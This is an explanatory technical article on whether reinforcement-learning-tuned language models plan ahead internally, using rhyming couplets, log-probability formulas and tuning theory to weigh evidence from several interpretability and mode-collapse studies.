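# Do RL-tuned language models plan ahead internally? Testing for planning with outputs, log-probabilities and internal interventions

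## The question and what counts as planning

A language model continues a text by adding one short unit at a time. Researchers who study planning want to know whether a model, while producing one word, already represents a later word internally, and whether that representation influences the words in between. Rhyming verse is a good test because the rhyme determines the sound of a line's last word long before the model reaches it.

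The standard example is a couplet, which *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have planned the second line, choosing *rabbit* at the end of the first line and building towards it, which would explain the comparison with a starving animal. Or it could have improvised, writing "His hunger was like a starving" because those words suit the subject, and only then finding a word that follows "starving" and rhymes with "grab it". The finished couplet is the same either way, so reading it can't show which happened. Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal state, saw the line change, and concluded from this that the model had planned.

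Most models that the public uses are trained further after they learn to predict text, often by reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models rhyme better than their untuned versions. If tuned models plan, reinforcement learning might have taught them to, or it might just have made them rely more on planning they were already doing.

### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

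Researchers usually work with the log-probability of a token, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after a given text. A token with a probability of one half has a (natural) log-probability of about −0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred has about −4.6. The logarithm is handy because the probability of a whole line is a product, with one factor for each token, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

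log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term in the formula concerns a single next token. The formula holds for any probability distribution over texts, including the distribution of lines that a careful poet would write, so the fact that a model writes one token at a time is not evidence against planning.

To turn its input into probabilities, a model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, at the position of each token. Current models are mostly transformers, which compute activations in a stack of layers. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe each layer as first fetching information from earlier positions, through a mechanism called attention, and then processing it with a second component. Later positions can use the activations of earlier ones, but not the reverse. Planning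 could take place in these activations, since whatever the model computes at the end of the first line of a couplet remains available throughout the second. The model also does a fixed amount of computation on each token, so if a task needs more than one position allows, some of the work has to happen earlier.

Developers train a *base model* only to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computations, so that the token that actually comes next receives a higher probability. People wrote most of that text, and people plan their sentences. A base model that guesses which rhyme a poet was heading for will predict the middle of the line a little better, so training will favour that guess. This gives some reason to expect planning, or something close to it, even before any tuning.

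### What tuning adds

A *tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests with good answers, and the objective is still to predict the next token of an existing text. Preference tuning starts from comparisons in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better than another. Some preference methods train the model directly on a stored set of these comparisons.

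In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes the training text itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores complete answers. The language model then produces many answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring answers and lowers the probability of those in low-scoring ones. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An *RL-tuned model* is one known to have been trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers call text that a model would produce itself *on-policy*, and text that somebody has made it continue *off-policy*.

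This difference matters for planning because when a model trains on existing text, its predictions don't affect which words come next. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the early tokens of an answer itself, and they get part of the credit for how the answer ends. If the reward model scores rhyming verse higher, the algorithm will reinforce words in the middle of a line that leave a good rhyme within reach, along with the internal computation that led to them. This is a reason to expect more planning after reinforcement learning, but it isn't proof, because a model that already anticipated rhymes could earn higher reward just by completing them more often.

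### A disagreement under a forum post

Those two possibilities come from a comment thread on the internet forum LessWrong, under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, which dates it to 8 November 2022. Mode collapse is the concentration of a tuned model's probability on a few outputs, and the post describes it in text-davinci-002, a tuned model from OpenAI. The original title attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The author later added a correction, saying that several credible sources had reported that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. The observations still apply to that tuned model, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

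After OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that month, one commenter offered rhyming poetry as a further example. ChatGPT could write long stretches of flawless rhyme, whereas earlier models had rhymed unconvincingly. But it wrote nearly everything in rhyming quatrains with an upbeat ending, even when asked for something else, and when given a simple pun, it offered six different explanations, all wrong. The commenter inferred that ChatGPT had no general grasp of sound and had instead memorised a stock of rhymes, which it kept to.

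In a footnote, the same commenter suspected that the tuned models look ahead more than base GPT-3 does, however much that is, because their verse seemed too good to be improvised. A model that ended one line on any plausible word, and looked for a rhyme only at the last token of the matching line, should fairly often find no word that rhymes and also fits the grammar and the sense. This argument has some merit, but it is in tension with the commenter's own diagnosis. If ChatGPT kept to a stock of familiar rhymes, it would seldom get stuck even if it improvised.

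A second commenter proposed another account, in which the base model always looks ahead and finds a few coherent directions the text might take. Ordinary training leads it to raise the probability of the first word of each direction only slightly, because the text usually goes somewhere else. Tuning then trains the model to concentrate on the directions it has found, because those reliably receive a high reward. In this account, the tuned model looks ahead about as much as before, but the result influences the output much more.

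Neither commenter used a formula, but a simple one brings out the difference:

P(next token) = w · P_plan(next token) + (1 − w) · P_rest(next token)

Here P_plan is the distribution over next tokens when the text is heading for a foreseen rhyme, P_rest covers every other continuation, and w is the weight on P_plan. If the second commenter was right, tuning raises w and leaves P_plan unchanged. If the first commenter was right, tuning improves P_plan itself, because the model foresees the rhyme earlier, foresees it more reliably, or finds better words to reach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "like" has a probability of 0.4 under P_plan and 0.05 under P_rest. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the model's probability of "like" from 0.085 to 0.365, a fourfold rise with no new planning. But a model with w at 0.5 and a probability of 0.68 under P_plan also gives 0.365, so the output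 alone does not show whether w or P_plan has changed.

The first commenter's reply gave a concrete example of much the same difficulty. Base models often abandon a poem halfway to comment on it or begin another. A tuned model that has stopped doing so will complete more rhymes even if it plans no better. The commenter doubted that log-probabilities, half-written lines or search trees could distinguish better planning from a greater tendency to finish poems, and suggested the problem as a test case for interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. The second commenter had thought that ordinary access to a model's outputs would be enough. They therefore disagree partly about reinforcement learning and partly about method, and the question of method has to be dealt with first.

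### Forward planning, backward planning and improvisation

Neither commenter defined planning, and the answer depends largely on the definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. The first is forward planning: the model must have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes the model to output it at a later position, with at least one token in between. The second is backward planning: the same representation must also cause the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits, so that the model works back from the goal to the words that precede it.

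Maar and colleagues use the same pair of terms a little more loosely. They define forward planning as creating representations that encode properties of a later word, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the words before it. They require causation only for *successful* planning, in which the representation brings about the goal word and the intermediate words make that word more likely. Their definition also allows the goal to be a rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with one another, such as all the words in *-ight*. That seems sensible for verse, where a model might fix the sound of an ending early and the exact word late. They also distinguish implicit planning, which takes place in the activations, from explicit planning, in which a model writes its plan out as text. Explicit planning, such as first printing a list of possible rhymes, is visible in the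 output and needs no special test.

The definition of planning has to include causation because a model's future tokens can be predictable even when it isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information out of a model's activations, could probably name the tokens several steps ahead. But the model needs no plan to count in twos, because each number follows from the one before it. A model that prints a single token forever is also perfectly predictable without a plan. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses.

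The second example is subtler because it involves a real causal link. When a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well form a representation of Austin, and if a researcher deleted that representation, the model might no longer write "Austin" two tokens later. The forward condition therefore holds. But the word in between, "is", can be predicted without knowing the capital of Texas, so the representation of Austin doesn't affect the choice of that word.

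One of Hanna and Ameisen's test prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected continuation is "an accountant". The article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. If the noun were *bookkeeper*, the article would have to be "a". A model that writes "an" because it has already represented *accountant* satisfies both conditions, over the shortest possible distance. Hanna and Ameisen built similar items from English verbs, where "there is" or "there are" depends on a number still to come, and from Spanish articles, where *el* or *la* depends on the gender of the coming noun. In each item, a short, common word carries information about a later one, provided the model already has that information.

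In a couplet, the distance is longer and there are more words to examine. "Like a starving" leads up to *rabbit*. A line meant to end on *habit*, which rhymes equally well, would need a different middle, such as "a powerful". If the middle changes along with the intended ending, the model is planning backwards. The alternative is improvisation, in which the model selects the rhyming word only when it reaches that position and has not chosen the earlier words to lead up to it. An improvising model can still rhyme, because attention makes "grab it" available at the last position of the second line.

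Forward planning alone is therefore rather weak evidence in verse. At the end of the first line, a representation of the sound of "grab it" might be a target for the next line or only a record of the line just finished. Either could cause a rhyme seven words later, and the difference between them is hard to state, let alone measure. The backward condition separates these two accounts of the carrot couplet, because a mere record of past sounds would not alter the middle of the next line.

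### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Before researchers had these definitions, they knew that a model's activations contain information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues distinguished two possible explanations, both of which involve later positions reading from earlier ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the present position that is of no use there, because a later position will need it. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same features happen to help later.

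Training can produce pre-caching because errors at later positions also affect how the model learns to compute at earlier ones. Suppose that each position i had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j. The training signal is then a sum of terms, each describing how θᵢ affects ℓⱼ, where j is the same as i or later. The terms with i equal to j improve the prediction at position i. The terms with i smaller than j train position i to help later predictions, and only these encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models without the second group of terms. Such a *myopic* model can still read its earlier activations, but it has not been trained to make them useful for later predictions. The *myopia gap* is the difference in error between the best myopic model and the best ordinary model. If the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough to predict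 about as well as the ordinary model, without pre-caching.

They first tried a task designed to need pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is x. If it is on, the correct answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. A model with two layers can do this easily if it computes each sine as the number arrives and adds up the stored results later. Otherwise it must compute ten sines in a single layer, which is far harder. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26. The ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p, and the myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Linear probes found sin(10x) in the ordinary models' activations where the strategy requires it. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because x has practically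 no linear correlation with sin(10x). The ordinary models pre-cached even with p at 0.01, when a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed.

The results were different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens. They measured error as cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token.

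| Version of GPT-2 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12. A model that cannot read earlier positions is worse by 2.05, so the myopic model keeps about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. It did better than the ordinary model on the first few tokens of a text, where there is little earlier context to use, but worse after that. Another model was trained to use all its computation for the present token, with a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplying its past activations. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary GPT-2 was giving up almost no accuracy on the present token to help predict later ones.

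The gap widened with larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible at the upper end. However, the Pythia models started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, because there was too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the models had little time to undo the effects of that training. Even the largest Pythia model tested is small by present standards. None of these models had gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiments concern what training on prediction alone produces.

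The GPT-2 result does not show that the model doesn't plan, although the paper's title suggests that reading, because pre-caching and planning are different things. A model that stores sines for later use is pre-caching, but it does no backward planning, because none of its output words prepares for a later one. The accountant example is the reverse. The representation of *accountant* helps the model write "an", the very next token, so it is useful immediately as well as one step later. Wu and colleagues would call this a breadcrumb, while Hanna and Ameisen would count it as planning. Backward planning always makes a planned word useful before the model writes it, so a myopic model could in principle learn to plan this way, and a small myopia gap is compatible with a good deal of planning.

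The same confusion affects the more recent *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), which tests Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from the activations at one position, then checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, features that looked pre-cached contributed less than features directly useful for predicting the next token. The paper takes this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. The conclusion about breadcrumbs seems fair, but the one about planning holds only if planning has to mean pre-caching. In any case, the researchers trained the maps on general text, in which few positions resemble the end of a rhyming line.

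How far ahead a model prepares probably depends on what it is writing. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares artificial grammars with path-finding problems, using a method that compresses a model's activations into a short code and measures how much information the code carries about later tokens. This information declined steadily after the first few tokens for the grammars, but stayed comparatively high for longer path-finding problems. These results are correlations, so they don't meet the causal conditions above, but they make it risky to generalise from ordinary prose to verse, where a line has to end on a particular sound.

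## How tuning changes a model's output probabilities

A model's word probabilities are the easiest place to look for planning, but tuning changes them whether or not the model plans. The ideal result of reinforcement learning has an exact formula, which implies that a model perfectly tuned to rhyme favors words that tend to lead to a rhyme, whatever computation it uses internally.

### The ideal tuned model

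Let π₀(x) be the probability that a model gives to a whole text x before reinforcement learning, π(x) the probability afterwards, and r(x) the reward of the text. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the texts that the model writes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this objective leads to collapse. If one text has the highest reward, the best model writes only that text, because any probability given to other texts lowers the average. The reward model scores each answer separately, so repeating the same couplet across a hundred answers doesn't lower the reward.

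The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E_π is the average over texts that the tuned model writes. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)), measures how far the distribution π is from π₀, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The number β sets how much the average reward must rise to offset a given divergence.

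To find the best π, put both terms into one sum over texts:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) [log π(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms in the bracket come from the logarithm of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). These products do not add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

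Two texts with the same reward have the same relative odds under π* as they did before tuning. If the reward depends only on whether a couplet rhymes, the ideal tuned model writes more rhyming couplets, but their probabilities relative to each other don't change. So if tuning makes a model concentrate on a few rhymes, either the reward is higher for those rhymes or training missed the optimum.

### From whole texts to single tokens

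A model chooses one token at a time, so the formula needs a version for single tokens. For an unfinished text s, let V(s) be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the ways in which the starting model would finish it. Adding up π* over all texts that begin with s gives π*(s) = π₀(s) · V(s)/Z. Now do the same for s followed by a token a, and divide the second result by the first. Z cancels, which leaves

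π*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · V(sa) / V(s)

Tuning multiplies each token's probability by the value of the text up to and including that token, divided by the value of the text before it. This raises the probability of tokens that make a high reward more likely and lowers the probability of tokens that make one less likely.

Suppose the base model gives word A a probability of 0.6 and word B a probability of 0.4. The line ends in a rhyme with probability 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. The reward is 1 for a rhyme and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, V is 0.9 + 0.1e ≈ 1.17 after A and 0.5 + 0.5e ≈ 1.86 after B. Before either word, V is the average of these two values weighted by the base model's probabilities, about 1.45.

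| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ideal tuning, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Ideal tuning, β = 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Base model, counting only lines that rhyme | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The base model writes A and then a rhyme with probability 0.06, and B and then a rhyme with probability 0.20, so B accounts for 0.20/0.26 of the rhyming lines. As β shrinks, the ideal tuned model approaches this row. At β = 1 it moves only partway there, raising the chance that the line rhymes from 0.26 to about 0.49.

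Let P_plan in the previous section's mixture formula be the distribution over next words in lines that end in a rhyme. Its probabilities are 0.23 and 0.77 both before and after tuning, and only its weight w changes, from 0.26 to 0.49. The ideal tuned model's outputs therefore change in the way the second commenter in the LessWrong dispute proposed, through a higher weight on rhyming continuations that were already there.

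Different computations inside the model can produce the same output probabilities. A base model can give A and B their probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without representing the rhyme at all, but the tuned model needs some information about which word more often leads to a rhyme. It might represent the rhyme and favour the word that leads there, or it might have learned from thousands of scored poems that words like B do well at that point in a line. Either would give B a probability of 0.51, so a change that looks from outside like mere reweighting could come from new internal planning or from a learned habit.

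The formula also applies outside reinforcement learning. *From r to Q* (2024) derives the same kind of token-level relation for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on stored comparisons. In that account, a model's probabilities encode a Q-function, which scores each possible next token by the reward expected if the model chooses it and continues well. The paper also proves that every language model is optimal in this sense for some reward function. The forward-looking interpretation is therefore weak evidence of planning, since it also fits a model that has learned only common word pairs.

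A token's log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model equals log(V(sa)/V(s)), so this difference may seem like a good test for planning.

### How real training departs from the ideal

Developers don't always use the penalty. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models, has none. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that including the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. If training stops partway, there is no particular reason to expect the model to match π*.

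Olmo 3's main versions go through two other kinds of tuning before reinforcement learning, so the starting model, π₀, is already tuned. A comparison of the finished model with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of all three stages.

Even with a penalty and plenty of training, a model may only approximate π*. Training reduces KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the model writes texts that are very unlikely under π*, but increases much less when the model leaves out some of the texts that π* favours. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes models' tendency to concentrate on one kind of solution to this asymmetry. The problem is worse when a model learns only from its own samples, because once it stops writing A, it can no longer learn which rhymes work well after A.

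At the exact optimum, the penalty keeps the probability of every text that the starting model could write above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents collapse, but the guarantee is weak. With β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward multiplies the odds between two texts by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a text can keep a nonzero probability and still never appear. I think *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better account, in which the reward objective itself creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only resists it.

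### Sharpening tokens and sharpening sequences

A simpler account is that tuning shifts probability toward the outputs a model already rated most likely, an effect known as sharpening. There are two ways to sharpen a language model, and they differ in how they account for later tokens.

The familiar way is to lower the temperature. At each step, the sampling routine raises every next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The temperature is 1/α. The alternative is to raise the probabilities of whole texts to the power α, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the power distribution. They prove that the two are not equivalent. Before rescaling, the weights of a token a after a text s are

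low temperature: p(a | s)^α

power distribution: p(a | s)^α · Σ p(f | s, a)^α

where the sum runs over every possible continuation f. It equals 1 if the model is certain how the text will go on after a, and gets smaller as the possibilities multiply. Low temperature leaves this factor out, so it compares the next tokens without regard to what they lead to.

Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token texts, but their printed probabilities add up to only 0.9, so the numbers here are changed to add up to one. Word A has probability 0.6 and three equally likely endings, and word B has probability 0.4 and only one ending. With α = 2, low temperature gives A and B weights of 0.36 and 0.16, which raises the probability of A to 0.69. The power distribution reduces A's weight to 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 and leaves B's at 0.16. B is then the more likely word, at 0.57, because the most likely text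 starts with it.

The power distribution is a special case of the KL-penalty optimum. If the reward of a text is its log-probability under the base model, and β = 1/(α − 1), then exp(r(x)/β) is p(x)^(α−1), and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x)^α. The token formula therefore still applies, with V now measuring how probable the continuations are. This kind of sharpening favours tokens that lead to predictable text, so it favours rhymes only where rhyming lines are more predictable than the alternatives.

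Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require considering every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by drafting a passage, choosing a random point in it, and having the model rewrite everything after that point. They keep or reject the rewrite using a rule that favours the more probable version, then repeat. With ten rewriting steps per block of 192 tokens, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

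On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature and 74.8 per cent with power sampling. The same model after reinforcement learning solved 78.5 per cent. Low temperature alone therefore brought most of the gain, and power sampling, which takes whole sequences into account, added about six points. When *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 harder competition problems from AIME, accuracy was 10 per cent, the same as with ordinary sampling. Over the AIME tests, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent.

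Karan and Du write that power sampling has an implicit bias towards planning. If so, the planning happens in the sampler, which generates text ahead and revises it. Power sampling leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the model computes the same activations for a given text. The choice of earlier tokens can therefore depend on later ones without any change in what the model represents internally.

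### Measurements of mode collapse

Tuned models' output probabilities are much more concentrated than those of base models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is calculated by averaging the entropy over the tokens of an answer and taking the exponential, where entropy is the average of −log p over a distribution's possible outcomes. A model that always splits its probability equally between four tokens has a branching factor of 4, and one that always puts all its probability on a single token has a branching factor of 1.

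Researchers drew 50 answers per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The tuned models' branching factors were usually two to five times lower. At the beginning of an answer the difference could be tenfold, for example 12 for a base model and 1.2 for a tuned one. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt.

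The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models. A model becomes more certain as it conditions on more of its own text, and this seems to need no plan. Yang and colleagues mention that the decline might reflect a model settling into a plan, but they found the same decline when the prompt was a string of random characters, which offers nothing to plan. When they replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued.

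Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They cut a reasoning model's exam answers at the 25th or the 200th token, sampled new endings, and found lower accuracy, which they read as a sign that the model had committed to a path. But if the same model produces both the opening and the new ending under the same settings, the spliced answer has exactly the same distribution as an uninterrupted one, so its expected accuracy can't fall. Something else in the procedure must explain the drop, perhaps the choice of openings or the scoring.

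Reinforcement learning causes less of the concentration than early discussion of mode collapse implied. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of one publicly released series of models during story writing. It fell from 4.05 to 2.35 in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, then lowered it to 2.17, and DPO lowered it by the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the total fall. This fits the corrected history of text-davinci-002, which showed mode collapse without having gone through RLHF.

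Karouzos and colleagues studied variety between answers instead of uncertainty within them. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, over 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" models are trained to reason at length before answering, the "Instruct" models answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

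| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The RL-Zero result is striking because this training has no KL penalty, and in theory its optimum is a collapsed model. Training evidently stopped far short of that optimum. Some effects, however, were much larger than the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct models' reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models also received no reward for creative writing. They kept nearly all their variety in stories, but an automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The Think and Instruct models won more than 97 per cent of such comparisons, with much less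 varied stories. It is still unknown whether rewarding a model for verse would make its verse less varied.

A model can become less varied without losing any good answers, for example if it stops writing lines that don't rhyme but keeps every rhyme it had. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) makes this distinction for reinforcement learning in general, and Karouzos and colleagues measured it by comparing only correct answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the lost diversity came from a narrower range of correct answers. On a set of programming problems the figure was 38 per cent, and the rest came from making fewer kinds of mistake.

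### Anchor spans and the blueprint reading

An earlier paper, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), took the concentration itself as a sign of planning. It compared Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions that it classes as RLHF models. The tuned models predicted existing text worse than their base models did, on text ranging from Wikipedia to chat data, and further training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. On passages whose last word depends on the whole passage, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked an average of 7.6 wrong tokens above the right one, compared with 10.0 for its tuned version.

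On text they had generated, however, the tuned models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models on their own text. Li and colleagues proposed that the tuned models give up some ability to predict other people's text in exchange for being able to predict their own upcoming text, and that they use *implicit blueprints* to write long answers.

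Their main evidence comes from 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and tuned models repeated short word sequences about equally often overall, then aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare proteins. The tuned models' answers shared *anchor spans*, passages of at least 30 characters that recur at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. For a question about Python and JavaScript, the same spans appeared word for word and in the same order, with varied text in between. The base models' answers did not share this structure. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of a tuned model's answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens.

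A model can produce numbers like these by repeating stock phrases. Suppose that once it has begun a phrase, it gives each next token a probability of 0.95. The model then completes a run of ten tokens in 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, of samples, and a run of 25 in 28 per cent. The close match is partly luck, but a per-token probability of 0.95 is unremarkable for models that average nearly 0.9 over all their text. Each token in this toy model depends only on the words before it, and nothing represents the end of the phrase in advance.

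Responses that return to a shared span after a varied passage are better evidence of planning, because responses built only by choosing likely next words would tend to keep diverging. But the prompt stays in the model's context throughout. If a comparison of Python and JavaScript usually moves from syntax to performance, a model can write the syntax paragraph in many ways and still begin the next one with its usual sentence on performance. Evidence of backward planning would have to show that the varied text prepares for the particular span that follows. Li and colleagues did not change an anchor span to see whether the text before it changed too.

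Li and colleagues also trained probes to predict tokens up to three positions beyond the next one. The probes did better on the tuned model's activations and text than on the base model's. But probes using the base model's activations predicted the tuned model's text better than probes using the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's text. At least part of the advantage therefore comes from the tuned model's text being easier to predict, which is also Li and colleagues' explanation.

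They also argue on theoretical grounds that an agent can't plan if its choices don't affect what happens next, and that it plans more easily the more control it has. A model that avoids unpredictable passages has fewer futures to consider, so narrowing its output would help it plan. That seems right, but narrowing also reduces the need to plan, as a stock of familiar rhymes would have done for ChatGPT.

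## What log-probabilities can and cannot show

Backward planning changes the words before a rhyme, so it must also change their probabilities. A researcher who can obtain those probabilities can look for the change without examining the model's activations. But tuning, the meaning of the first line and the model's familiarity with certain phrases also affect these probabilities, so a useful test has to separate their effects from that of the rhyme.

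### The chance of a rhyme at the last word

The simplest test gives the model a couplet without its last word and adds up the probabilities of all the words that rhyme. A base model can do badly here for reasons unrelated to rhyme. It may put much of its probability on words that carry the line past its natural end, or on breaking off to discuss the poem. The remedy is to count only words that end the line:

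rhyme score = P(the next word rhymes and ends the line) / P(the next word ends the line)

The probability that a word ends the line is the probability of the word multiplied by the probability that a line break follows it, either directly or after punctuation. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, the word's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The numbers in this table are invented.

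| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming word that ends the line | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Other word that ends the line | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Anything else | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Rhyme score | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The tuned model completes the rhyme three times as often only because it finishes the line three times as often. Reporting the denominator, here the probability of finishing the line, is also useful because a score based on 1 per cent of a model's probability is weak evidence of how the model normally writes.

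Maar and colleagues measured rhyming by sampling 50 second lines for each of 20 first lines per rhyme family and counting how many ended in the right family. Larger models rhymed more often than smaller ones, and tuned models more often than base models. Differences in how the models split words into tokens explained neither result. The measure counts a second line as a miss if the model has stopped writing verse, which may account for some of the gap between base and tuned models.

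The measured rhyme rate also depends on how rhyme is defined. Hanna and Ameisen used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the lines of a couplet had the same last vowel and final consonants. By that standard, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family, rhymed in about 60 per cent of couplets. When they also accepted pairs that share only a vowel, such as *craze* and *page*, the figure was about 80 per cent.

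The rhyme score measures only rhyming skill, which an improvising model can also have. A low score doesn't rule out planning either, because the supplied line may suit a different ending from the one the model would have planned. For example, a model that would have written "His hunger was a powerful habit" may score poorly when given "His hunger was like a starving".

### Two first lines with different sounds

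A better test changes the required rhyme and watches the words before it. The researcher writes two first lines that end in near-synonyms:

- The traveller sat down upon a stone
- The traveller sat down upon a rock

The second line begins "And listened for the" in both versions. It could continue with "ringing of his phone", which rhymes with *stone*, or "ticking of his clock", which rhymes with *rock*. The researcher then compares the model's next-word probabilities in the two versions, first after "And", then after "And listened", and so on. If the probabilities already differ several words before the end, something about the last word of the first line is affecting the model's predictions in the middle of the second.

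A difference alone isn't enough, because it might have nothing to do with rhyme. The next step is to check whether the favoured words make the required rhyme more likely. One way is to remove the first line, let the model finish the second line many times after each candidate word, and count how many endings have the required rhyme. Here is an example, again with invented numbers.

| Next word | Probability after "stone" | Probability after "rock" | Line then rhymes with "stone" | Line then rhymes with "rock" |
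|---|---|---|---|---|
| ringing | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| ticking | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| any other | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the other words keep their individual probabilities, the KL divergence of the "stone" distribution from the "rock" distribution is about 0.09. Weighting the last column by each distribution shows whether the shift helps the rhyme. The chance of a line that rhymes with *rock* is 3.9 per cent under the "rock" distribution and 2.4 per cent under the "stone" distribution. For a line that rhymes with *stone*, the chances are 2.4 per cent and 3.5 per cent. Each first line therefore favours next words that make its own rhyme more likely. The effect is small, but a real test would average it over many pairs of lines.

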